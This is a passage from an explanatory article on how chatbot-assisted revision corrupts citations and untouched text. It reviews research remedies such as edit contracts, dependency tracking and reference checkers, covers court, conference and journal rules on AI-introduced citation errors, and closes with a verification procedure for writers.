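$$3.46 + \frac{0.81}{7} \approx 3.58$$

Pressure had lowered adherence from 3.77 to 3.45, so by this estimate the recaps recovered somewhat more than a third of the loss. A modest effect is to be expected, because the models could already restate the constraints almost perfectly without a recap, and the user's next request still pushed the models away from the brief as much as before.

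Software can also repeat a correction for the user. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) describes a research tool that summarises a user's saved sources and writes a new summary whenever the collection changes. If the user corrects a point, the tool stores the new wording with its source. It then adds the correction to the prompt for every later summary, with an instruction to use that wording exactly and leave out the original.

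This comes close to the list of agreed changes that an ordinary chat lacks. It should protect a correction from context loss, and also from dilution if the stored text sits near the new request. Nobody measured whether the corrections lasted. The study had 36 students, half of whom used this tool, and the researchers measured how quickly the students resumed their work after a week and what they learned. The tool also keeps earlier summaries in the conversation, so the rejected wording can remain in the context alongside the instruction to avoid it.

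### Planning the edit or giving it to another model

The deep research agents tested by Chen and colleagues made most requested changes but damaged other parts of their reports. The team tried two remedies on 75 of the research questions, with OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan before the agent saw it. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revised the report with the help of a search tool. Chen and colleagues chose this model because it follows instructions well. These are the results after a request for a change in content:

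| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Change in coverage (points) | Change in citation faithfulness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

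The plan cut the break rate by almost half, and the reviser cut it by more than 60%. With either remedy, the report covered more of the experts' requirements after a revision than before it, which was not the case when OpenAI's agent worked alone.

The citations got worse after a separate reviser worked on the reports from OpenAI's agent. Sources supported 74.6% of the cited claims before the revision and about 44% after it.

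Another measure shows how this happened. Claim groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that the cited sources support. It fell from 37.7% to 28.3% with the reviser, a smaller drop than the fall to 23.8% without a remedy. The two measures can move differently if the share of claims with a citation changes:

$$\frac{\text{cited claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{\text{groundedness}}{\text{faithfulness}}$$

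Calculated from the averages, this share rises from about 51% in the first reports to 64% after the reviser edited them. So the reviser seems to have attached citations to more of the text, while a smaller share of the citations held up. Readers who take a citation as a sign that somebody checked the claim would be worse off.

Both remedies helped much less with format requests. The break rate for OpenAI's agent fell from 19.1% to 14.5% with a plan and to 16.8% with the reviser, while DR Tulu's rate hardly changed. In DR Tulu's reports, the reviser lowered groundedness by 20 points after requests that concerned only presentation.

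It isn't clear whether separating the writer from the reviser caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that research agents are built for long searches and are poor at local edits. If so, someone who revises a draft in an ordinary chat may gain less from adding another model. Sending several corrections in one message also lowered the break rate in this study, and it doesn't require another model.

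### Limiting what an edit can touch

Even with a plan, the model can still change other passages. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a method borrowed from databases. Before the edit, a model translates the user's instruction into a contract that specifies the current version of the document, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the exact fragments that must remain. A model then prepares the edit, and software saves it only if it meets every condition. In one example, the user wants a new title for a paper. The contract allows two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels.

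The largest test used 30 small edits to documents in LaTeX, a markup system for academic papers. Three models attempted each edit twice with every method. The test software also interfered before the save, such as by removing protected text or altering a file as a co-author might.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Changing a passage, no further guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
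| Changing a passage, bound to its content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Merging the change with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The researchers planted these faults to test the guards, so 132 does not measure how often models damage documents. Changing only a passage did not protect the rest of the document from other errors, and neither did Git, the program that software developers use to combine versions. Git handled all 36 runs in which a co-author had edited elsewhere or the document had changed since the preview. But it merged most of the planted faults without reporting a conflict, because it checks whether changes overlap and has no record of what the user authorised.

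Review by a second model made some contracts fit the instruction better, but fewer tasks succeeded with the review than without it in this test. A contract can be too strict as well as too loose. In a smaller test, slightly fewer tasks succeeded with contracts written by the researchers than with those written by the models.

A contract also doesn't check whether the new text is right. One model was supposed to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but changed the same words in a hidden comment instead. The edit met every condition, so the software accepted it. Chen and colleagues say that their results do not establish factual correctness. In the hospital paragraph, a contract could guarantee that "14 wards" stays in the text, but a model could still replace Halvorsen with a new fictitious earplug study.

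LEDGER, Microsoft's document editor, addresses the opposite risk, that a targeted edit leaves related passages out of date. It first records which passages refer to a figure, rely on a definition or discuss the same topic. For each edit, the model receives the target and the passages linked to it, typically 10% to 15% of the document. Software then checks references and terms.

In 1,900 test edits with six models, Wang and colleagues found that average consistency rose from 56.6% to 76.5%. Both their method and the main baseline changed only the target section, so the result can't show whether targeted edits are better than full rewrites. The baseline model read the whole document, and the gain came from choosing the context and checking the result. Without the map of dependencies, consistency fell by about 14 points, and without the final check by about 5.

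LEDGER reached only 54% when an edit moved or renumbered sections, because one such change can affect references throughout a document. Its consistency score also covers structure, such as whether "Figure 2" still points to a figure, but a sentence about that figure can be false without lowering the score.

DELEGATE-52 seems to contradict this evidence for limited edits. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools to read files, write files and run code, so the models could have changed a few lines and left the rest alone. After 20 interactions, their scores were about 6 points lower on average than when they wrote out every document in full. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them, and GPT 4.1 scored 40.4% with them and 49.5% without.

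The models mostly didn't use the tools for small changes. GPT 4.1 wrote the new files itself in 75% of cases and relied on code alone in 10%. Even GPT 5.4 wrote them itself slightly more often than it used code. The models therefore often did full rewrites anyway, while also making about eight to twelve tool calls per task and processing two to five times as much input. About four-fifths of the average gap had appeared after the first round trip, which suggests that handling the tools caused trouble from the start and didn't add much damage at each later step.

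The edits also differed in size. A model that merges a charity's ledger from separate files has to move nearly every entry, so changing two lines wouldn't be enough. RevGuard's tasks were small enough for a limit on changed lines to make sense, and its software enforced the limit. The evidence is consistent if limits help with small corrections and optional tools don't help much with large reorganisations. Most corrections to an article are small. In the deletion tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded far more often when the instruction identified the exact lines to remove.

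Removing unneeded files from the context helped more than the tools did. After 20 interactions, it raised the four models' scores by about 3 to 8 points, with GPT 5.2 improving from 66.1% to 74.5%. The benefit was much smaller after only two interactions, so a user who tried it briefly might conclude that it made no difference.

### Changing the model

Companies can also train a model to cope better with a messy conversation. In the Intent-Eval study, Chen and colleagues developed a method called Intent-OPSD, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees one clean message that contains only the requirements still in force. The student sees the whole dialogue, including any value that the user rejected or replaced. As the student writes its answer, the software compares the two copies' probabilities for each next token and adjusts the student to bring them closer:

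$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{JS}\left(p_t^{\text{student}},\, p_t^{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they are identical. After training, the student runs on its own.

Across four small or medium-sized models, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, a gain of 10.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 47.4%. The gain was uneven:

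| Dialogue | Before training | After Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| With clarifying questions | 42.7% | 55.6% |
| A change proposed and accepted | 41.0% | 50.9% |
| A change proposed and rejected | 31.5% | 38.6% |

The training helped least with rejected changes. Before it, accuracy was 14.6 points lower in dialogues with a rejected change than in uninterrupted ones, and afterwards it was 20.9 points lower. Most of the improvement seems to come from better handling of tasks spread over several messages. One model, Qwen3-8B, got worse at mathematics problems with a rejected change, with accuracy falling from 37.9% to 23.3%. The 10.8-point average overstates the benefit for somebody whose chatbot keeps bringing back a deleted study.

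Other methods make a model follow an instruction more strongly. An early one is split-softmax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 in their study of instruction drift. It acts on the attention weights. Let $\pi$ be the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. The method raises this share to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains one:

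$$w_i' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, w_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, w_i & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

If the system prompt receives 1.5% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to about 12%. At $k = 1$ nothing changes. When the share rises, everything else, including the draft, receives less attention. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Leins and colleagues point out that users of commercial chatbots don't have it.

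*DIAL* (2026) describes a more recent way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction. It starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one calculated with the instruction and one without, and combines them at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha} \times p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose an em dash has a 10% chance of coming next without a ban and a 2% chance with one. At $\alpha = 1$ the chance stays at 2%. At $\alpha = 2$ it falls to about 0.4%, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it rises to about 4.5%. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the text starts to lose coherence. Calculating the probabilities with and without the ban for every token would be slow, so DIAL trains a small add-on to imitate the result in one pass, keeping 96% to 99% of the model's normal speed.

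Scores for persona instructions rose as the setting increased, and combining the add-on with an ordinary prompt improved compliance with checkable instructions. The add-on receives the instruction separately from the conversation, so in principle the instruction's effect shouldn't weaken as the transcript grows. The main results don't show whether the add-on would still work in the twentieth reply of a drafting session.

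### Checking references

None of the editing methods above shows whether a cited work exists. The simplest check is to look up its title in a library catalogue or database. This catches invented titles but misses real titles with false authors, which were more common among the references that Denny and colleagues confirmed.

A stricter lookup also compares the other details, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their test. That would expose a false author or year in a draft. But a tool that treats every mismatch as a fabrication will raise many false alarms, because databases contain misspelled names and a paper may exist both as a preprint and as a journal article with a different year.

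Badalova and Mayr measured how often five existing tools flag real references as fabricated. At those rates, a tool would wrongly flag about 8 to 20 of the 27 real references in an article that also had three fabricated ones. The writer would have to look up each of these by hand, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Databases also occasionally list works that don't exist, so a match doesn't prove that a reference is real.

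Even a perfect lookup would accept a citation of Illingworth's paper for the false claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Finding that error requires comparing the sentence with the source. The research tool built by Momeni and Hoeber tries to do this with GPT-4o-mini, which marks each point in a summary as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. Two experts reviewed 60 of these ratings and found that the tool had missed 22% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 14% of the supported ones, sometimes because the source made the same point in different words.

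These percentages are rough because the sample contained 15 verdicts of each kind, and the reported precision of 0.91 for "supported" doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 15. The model is also old, and a newer one may well do better. But a checker that misses about one unsupported claim in five can't replace reading the source, especially if a "supported" label makes the writer less likely to open it.

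Each of these checks covers only the version of the text that was checked. A later revision can add an unchecked reference or change a claim that a sound reference supported.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Measured effect | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the model's reply | The error stays in the transcript, and the model rewrites sound text | More accurate than feedback messages for three small models, with 79% fewer tokens | The user has to find dependent passages |
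| Editing the model's reasoning | The model continues from a faulty step | Correction success improved by more than 25% | The model can reproduce the old ending |
| General reminders | An instruction loses influence | Drift reduced by 22–38% | Drift continues |
| Reminders that name the fault | An instruction loses influence | Drift reduced by 87%, probably an overestimate | Some drift continues |
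| Recaps of the brief | Later requests conflict with it | Fewer breaches for some models | No improvement for others |
| Stored corrections | Context loss and dilution | Not measured | Rejected wording may stay in the context |
| Edit plan | An agent changes too much | OpenAI's break rate fell from 29.6% to 16.1% | Citation faithfulness fell by 26 points |
| Separate reviser | An agent changes too much | OpenAI's break rate fell from 29.6% to 10.7% | Citation faithfulness fell by 30 points |
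| Edit contracts | Changes go beyond the request | No planted faults saved, against 120 or more with passage edits or Git | False content can meet every condition |
| LEDGER | An edit leaves related passages out of date | Consistency rose from 56.6% to 76.5% | Only 54% when sections move |
| Basic file tools | Full rewrites | Scores about 6 points lower | Models still wrote out whole files |
| Removing unneeded files | Irrelevant text distracts the model | Scores about 3 to 8 points higher | GPT 5.4 still lost 22% of content |
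| Intent-OPSD | Rejected and replaced values keep their influence | Accuracy rose by 10.8 points | Rejected changes still cause many errors |
| DIAL | The model follows an instruction too weakly | Persona scores rose with the setting | Effect in long drafting sessions unknown |
| Looking up references | Invented works | Catches invented titles, but tools wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of 71 real references | False claims about real works |
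| Checking claims against sources | A real source doesn't support the claim | Found about 78% of unsupported claims | Missed about 22% and raised false alarms |

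## What professional writers are required to do, and a procedure that fits the evidence

With every remedy tested so far, a person still has to check the final text. Courts, conferences and publishers have begun to set similar rules about who that person is. Whoever signs or submits a text is responsible for every reference in it, regardless of which tool produced the reference. The rules differ more on whether writers must disclose their use of AI and whether they get a chance to correct errors.

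### Courts

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, gave one of the most detailed statements of lawyers' duties in its order in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). The order concerns Mike Sethi and William Rounds, who represented a group of asylum seekers. Unlicensed law graduates wrote their firm's briefs, and the two lawyers didn't normally check the citations. The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist and attributed quotations to two real opinions that don't contain them.

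Rounds found the two fictitious cases himself while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors", replacing "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The names are similar, but the real cases don't support the points in the brief. *Lai* doesn't mention affidavits. Sethi's motion also changed "affidavits" to "corroboration" in one passage, but Sethi missed a second passage that cited "Lay" on affidavits and left both false quotations in place.

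The Ninth Circuit did not punish the use of AI. Its rules apply when a lawyer signs and files a document, and the signature attests that the lawyer has reviewed it. The lawyer has to read every cited authority to confirm that it is real, contains the quoted words and supports the argument. Neither delegating the work nor a firm's ban on AI excuses a failure to do this. The court also thinks that false descriptions of real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them takes close reading.

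Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and may not practise before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must declare in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI and which tool. The penalties are heavy mainly because of what happened after the first brief. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court wrote that an early admission might have brought a lighter penalty. A lawyer who discovers an error must immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose where the error came from. If a cited case never existed, the lawyer must say so as well as replace it with a real one.

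Other courts have set different terms for corrections. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes *Williams v. Honl*, in which the Oregon Court of Appeals let a party replace a faulty brief but required a special certification if the same lawyer submitted the new one. The lawyers also had to pay the other side just over $8,000 for its work on the faulty brief and the proceedings that followed. A federal court in California was stricter in a 2025 case. It let the defendant refile its motion without the hallucinated citations, but not add new authorities or arguments in their place. That order rules out new false citations but leaves some claims without support.

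Barago also gives an example of a good correction. When opponents pointed out errors in a motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm reviewed its other submissions in the case and reported its findings to the court. The lawyers in *Lacey*, by contrast, had replaced only the two citations that the special master named.

Lawyers who are responsible for citation errors aren't always punished. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

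### Conferences and journals

The language-processing conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 after accepting them, because they cited literature that doesn't exist. Software flagged suspicious references and people confirmed each one. The organisers require authors to check by hand that every source exists and is relevant, and they treat a false reference the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. Authors can't reverse the rejection by deleting the reference. They have to go through the normal resubmission process, which is severe for somebody with one bad reference in an otherwise sound paper.

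The preprint archive arXiv bans authors for a year, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model produced, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and comments that the model left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026).

This makes arXiv's rule harder to apply than ACL's, because arXiv's depends on how the error arose. Someone could end up with a false reference without using a chatbot, by copying the nonexistent paper that Sakai and colleagues found in Google Scholar. Research integrity experts also doubt that arXiv can police the ban at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt is reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues estimated that nearly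 four-fifths of nonexistent references were getting past arXiv's moderators before the ban.

Medical journals put more weight on disclosure. Many follow the recommendations of the ICMJE, whose *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes people responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI and for citing appropriate sources. RheumNow summarises a journal policy that requires no disclosure for grammar and spelling checks. For other uses, authors must name the software and its version, give the dates and explain what it did. The policy bars any use of AI on the references.

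Disclosing AI use helps an editor know where to look for errors, but it doesn't make a nonexistent reference real, as JournalMetrics points out when discussing the JAMA Network's August 2026 policy.

### Wikipedia and KPMG

Wikipedia's rules focus more on limiting the use of language models than on disclosure. Since March 2026, its guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited using them to generate or rewrite article content. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), the previous version covered only new articles, and more than 40 editors took part in the discussion that led to the change. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one for translation, under separate rules. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia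 bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that a model can do more than the editor asked and change a sentence so that its sources no longer support it. Chen and colleagues measured much the same effect when research agents revised their reports.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025, without supervision by a court or conference. The report used case studies to show how companies around the world were adopting AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

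GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could trace supported the case studies that cited them. Twelve did so fully, seven did so partly and 14 did not. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully did, compared with 11 of the 28 faulty ones. In one source, about the telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human employees.

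GPTZero sells the checking tool it used, so it benefits from finding errors, and it admits that the tool also flags citations it can't verify online. Some of the paraphrased titles may just be careless shorthand. But GPTZero isn't the only one to have reported false claims. The bank UBS, Transport for London, Britain's health service and the Swiss national railway each told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026).

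KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. In its reply, printed in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm says it expects staff to validate content and verify sources, but doesn't explain what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the tool and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

| Setting | AI use and disclosure | What the writer must check | After an error |
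|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | AI allowed, with no general duty to disclose it | Every authority, read by the lawyer who signs | Immediate notice, including the source of the error; fines and suspension possible |
| ACL | Origin of a false reference makes no difference | Existence and relevance of every source | Rejection, then normal resubmission |
| arXiv | AI allowed | All content | One-year ban if the evidence is incontrovertible |
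| Journal policy in RheumNow | Disclosure except for grammar and spelling; no AI in references | Accuracy of all AI-assisted content | Not specified |
| Wikipedia | Only refinements and translation | Every suggestion from the model | Other editors can remove the text |
| KPMG | Internal guidelines | Content and independent sources | Report withdrawn and under review |

KPMG had guidelines, Sethi and Rounds said their firm banned AI, and Sullivan & Cromwell told the court that its lawyers hadn't followed its policies. A general policy evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone opens the sources, so it helps to decide who will do this and at what stage.

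### A working procedure

The following five steps each rest on separate experiments or cases, so how well they work in combination is still a matter of judgement.

1. Keep the master text outside the chat, in a program that saves every version. The chat mixes current and rejected drafts, so the writer should paste the current passage into each request. Saved versions and the chat log also make it possible to say where an error came from, which the Ninth Circuit now expects of lawyers.

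2. Ask for targeted edits. The model needs the passage, enough surrounding text to make sense of it, and preferably all the corrections in one message, which did less damage in the tests of research agents. Removing a false reference needs no model. The writer can delete it from the master text, then look for sentences that depended on it.

3. Compare the old and new versions with software. Most word processors have a command that marks every added or deleted word. A tired reader may not notice that 14 wards have become 40, and the model's own assurance that it changed nothing else is weak evidence. The comparison is much less useful after a full rewrite, because it marks nearly every sentence. In that case the writer can at least compare the references, quotations and figures separately.

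4. Begin a new chat from the clean text after a major correction. In the Intent-Eval experiments, merely mentioning a rejected value lowered accuracy, and a new chat leaves it behind. The writer should paste in the style rules again but not the name of the rejected source, even in a ban, and should check that saved memory hasn't kept it. A new chat doesn't make a full rewrite safe, though, as the results of DELEGATE-52 show.

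5. Check every reference and quotation after the last machine edit. This means confirming that the work exists, that the details are right, that the quoted words appear in it and that it supports the sentence. If the writer later asks for one more machine edit, the comparison in step 3 shows which passages need another check.

Doing only part of step 5 can leave false quotations in the text. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports on Jason Greaves, a lawyer who drafted a motion with Claude. He told the judge that he had reviewed the cited cases generally to confirm that they applied, but hadn't double-checked the quotations, some of which were "phantom".

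Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, has run into the same limit. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes spot checks that focused mainly on whether citations were real. By January 2026 the organisation was warning that the sources cited in chatbot text often did not support it.

### Thirty references and five rewrites

Suppose an article has 30 references and goes through five full rewrites, and that each rewrite has a 2% chance of altering any one reference. There are then 150 opportunities for an alteration, and the probability of at least one is

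$$1-(1-0.02)^{30\times 5} = 1-0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

By the end, the model would have altered about three of the 30 references on average. Some changes might be harmless, such as a missing comma, but the writer can't know that without checking.

The 2% rate is an assumption, not a measurement, and so is the independence of the errors. Changing either one changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one altered reference |
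|---|---|
| Five full rewrites, 2% per reference | 95% |
| Five full rewrites, 0.2% per reference | 26% |
| Five full rewrites, each with a 6% chance of altering ten references together | 27% |
| Five targeted edits, each exposing two references at 2% | 18% |

The third row has the same average rate as the first, because a 6% chance of losing ten references out of 30 comes to 2% per reference. But the errors occur together, as they tended to in DELEGATE-52. Most articles would keep every reference intact through five rewrites, and the rest would have at least ten wrong. A writer whose last few articles were fine could easily conclude that checking is unnecessary.

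As the fourth row shows, targeted edits help even if the model is no more accurate, because it has ten opportunities to alter a reference instead of 150.

### What checking costs

A fair test of whether a chatbot saves time would measure drafting time and checking time on the same articles. Without such a test, assumed figures can at least show what the answer depends on.

If it takes ten minutes to find a source, locate the passage and compare it with the sentence, checking 30 references takes five hours. A writer who saved four hours of drafting by using a chatbot then loses an hour overall. A writer who has already read the sources and kept notes with page numbers might need only three minutes per reference, or an hour and a half, and would save two and a half hours overall. Rechecking all 30 references after each of five rewrites takes 25 hours at ten minutes each, which is a good reason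 to leave the full check until the end and use software comparisons along the way.

Software can speed up the search for cited works that don't exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the automated check in Topaz's *Lancet* study had a precision of 91%, well above the seven in ten that The Slop reported. At 91%, about one flag in eleven would be wrong, so somebody has to check every flag. The writer still has to read the real papers, which usually takes longer.

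Writers who don't check their citations often leave that work to other people. In *Williams*, the other side's lawyers did the checking and recovered about $8,000. A New York federal judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the people who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Both sums cover legal argument as well as checking, so they don't show how much it costs to verify a reference. Volunteers, such as Wikipedia's editors, can't bill for this work, and Wikipedia's page on large language models reminds editors that others shouldn't have to clean up after them.

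### Short edits and sourced prose

The tools still seem worthwhile for short edits with clear limits. A writer can ask for a tighter paragraph, a grammar correction or five possible headlines, and check the result against the original in a minute or two. In experiments, the tools also did better on the easy tasks in OfficeEditBench and the shorter documents in DELEGATE-52.

Several organisations limit AI to roughly the same kind of light editing. The position paper track of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, allows AI in the main text only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes, and authors have to state how they used it. Wikipedia makes a similar exception for refinements. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar, so a short edit is safer mainly because the writer can see all of it.

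Chatbots are much less suited to drafting prose that relies on sources. The model can change the claim, the citation or the relation between them, and only someone with the source open can tell. If the writer hasn't read the sources, checking the draft means doing the research the chatbot was supposed to save. Asking for the prose first also risks the problem in Deloitte's report, where new references had to be found for sentences already written.

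Newer models weaken this argument, but the person who signs the work must still read the sources. By some accounts these models invent fewer references, and they may soon preserve long documents well enough that full rewrites are a minor risk. People also misquote and miscite without any help, as the Ninth Circuit points out. But a lower error rate makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

Finding the sources before asking a chatbot to write probably matters more than which model the writer uses. A writer who has the study by Adler and Moreno open can ask for a shorter sentence about its 14 wards and check the answer in seconds. If the writer asks for a paragraph on earplugs with three supporting studies, somebody still has to find those studies and read them.
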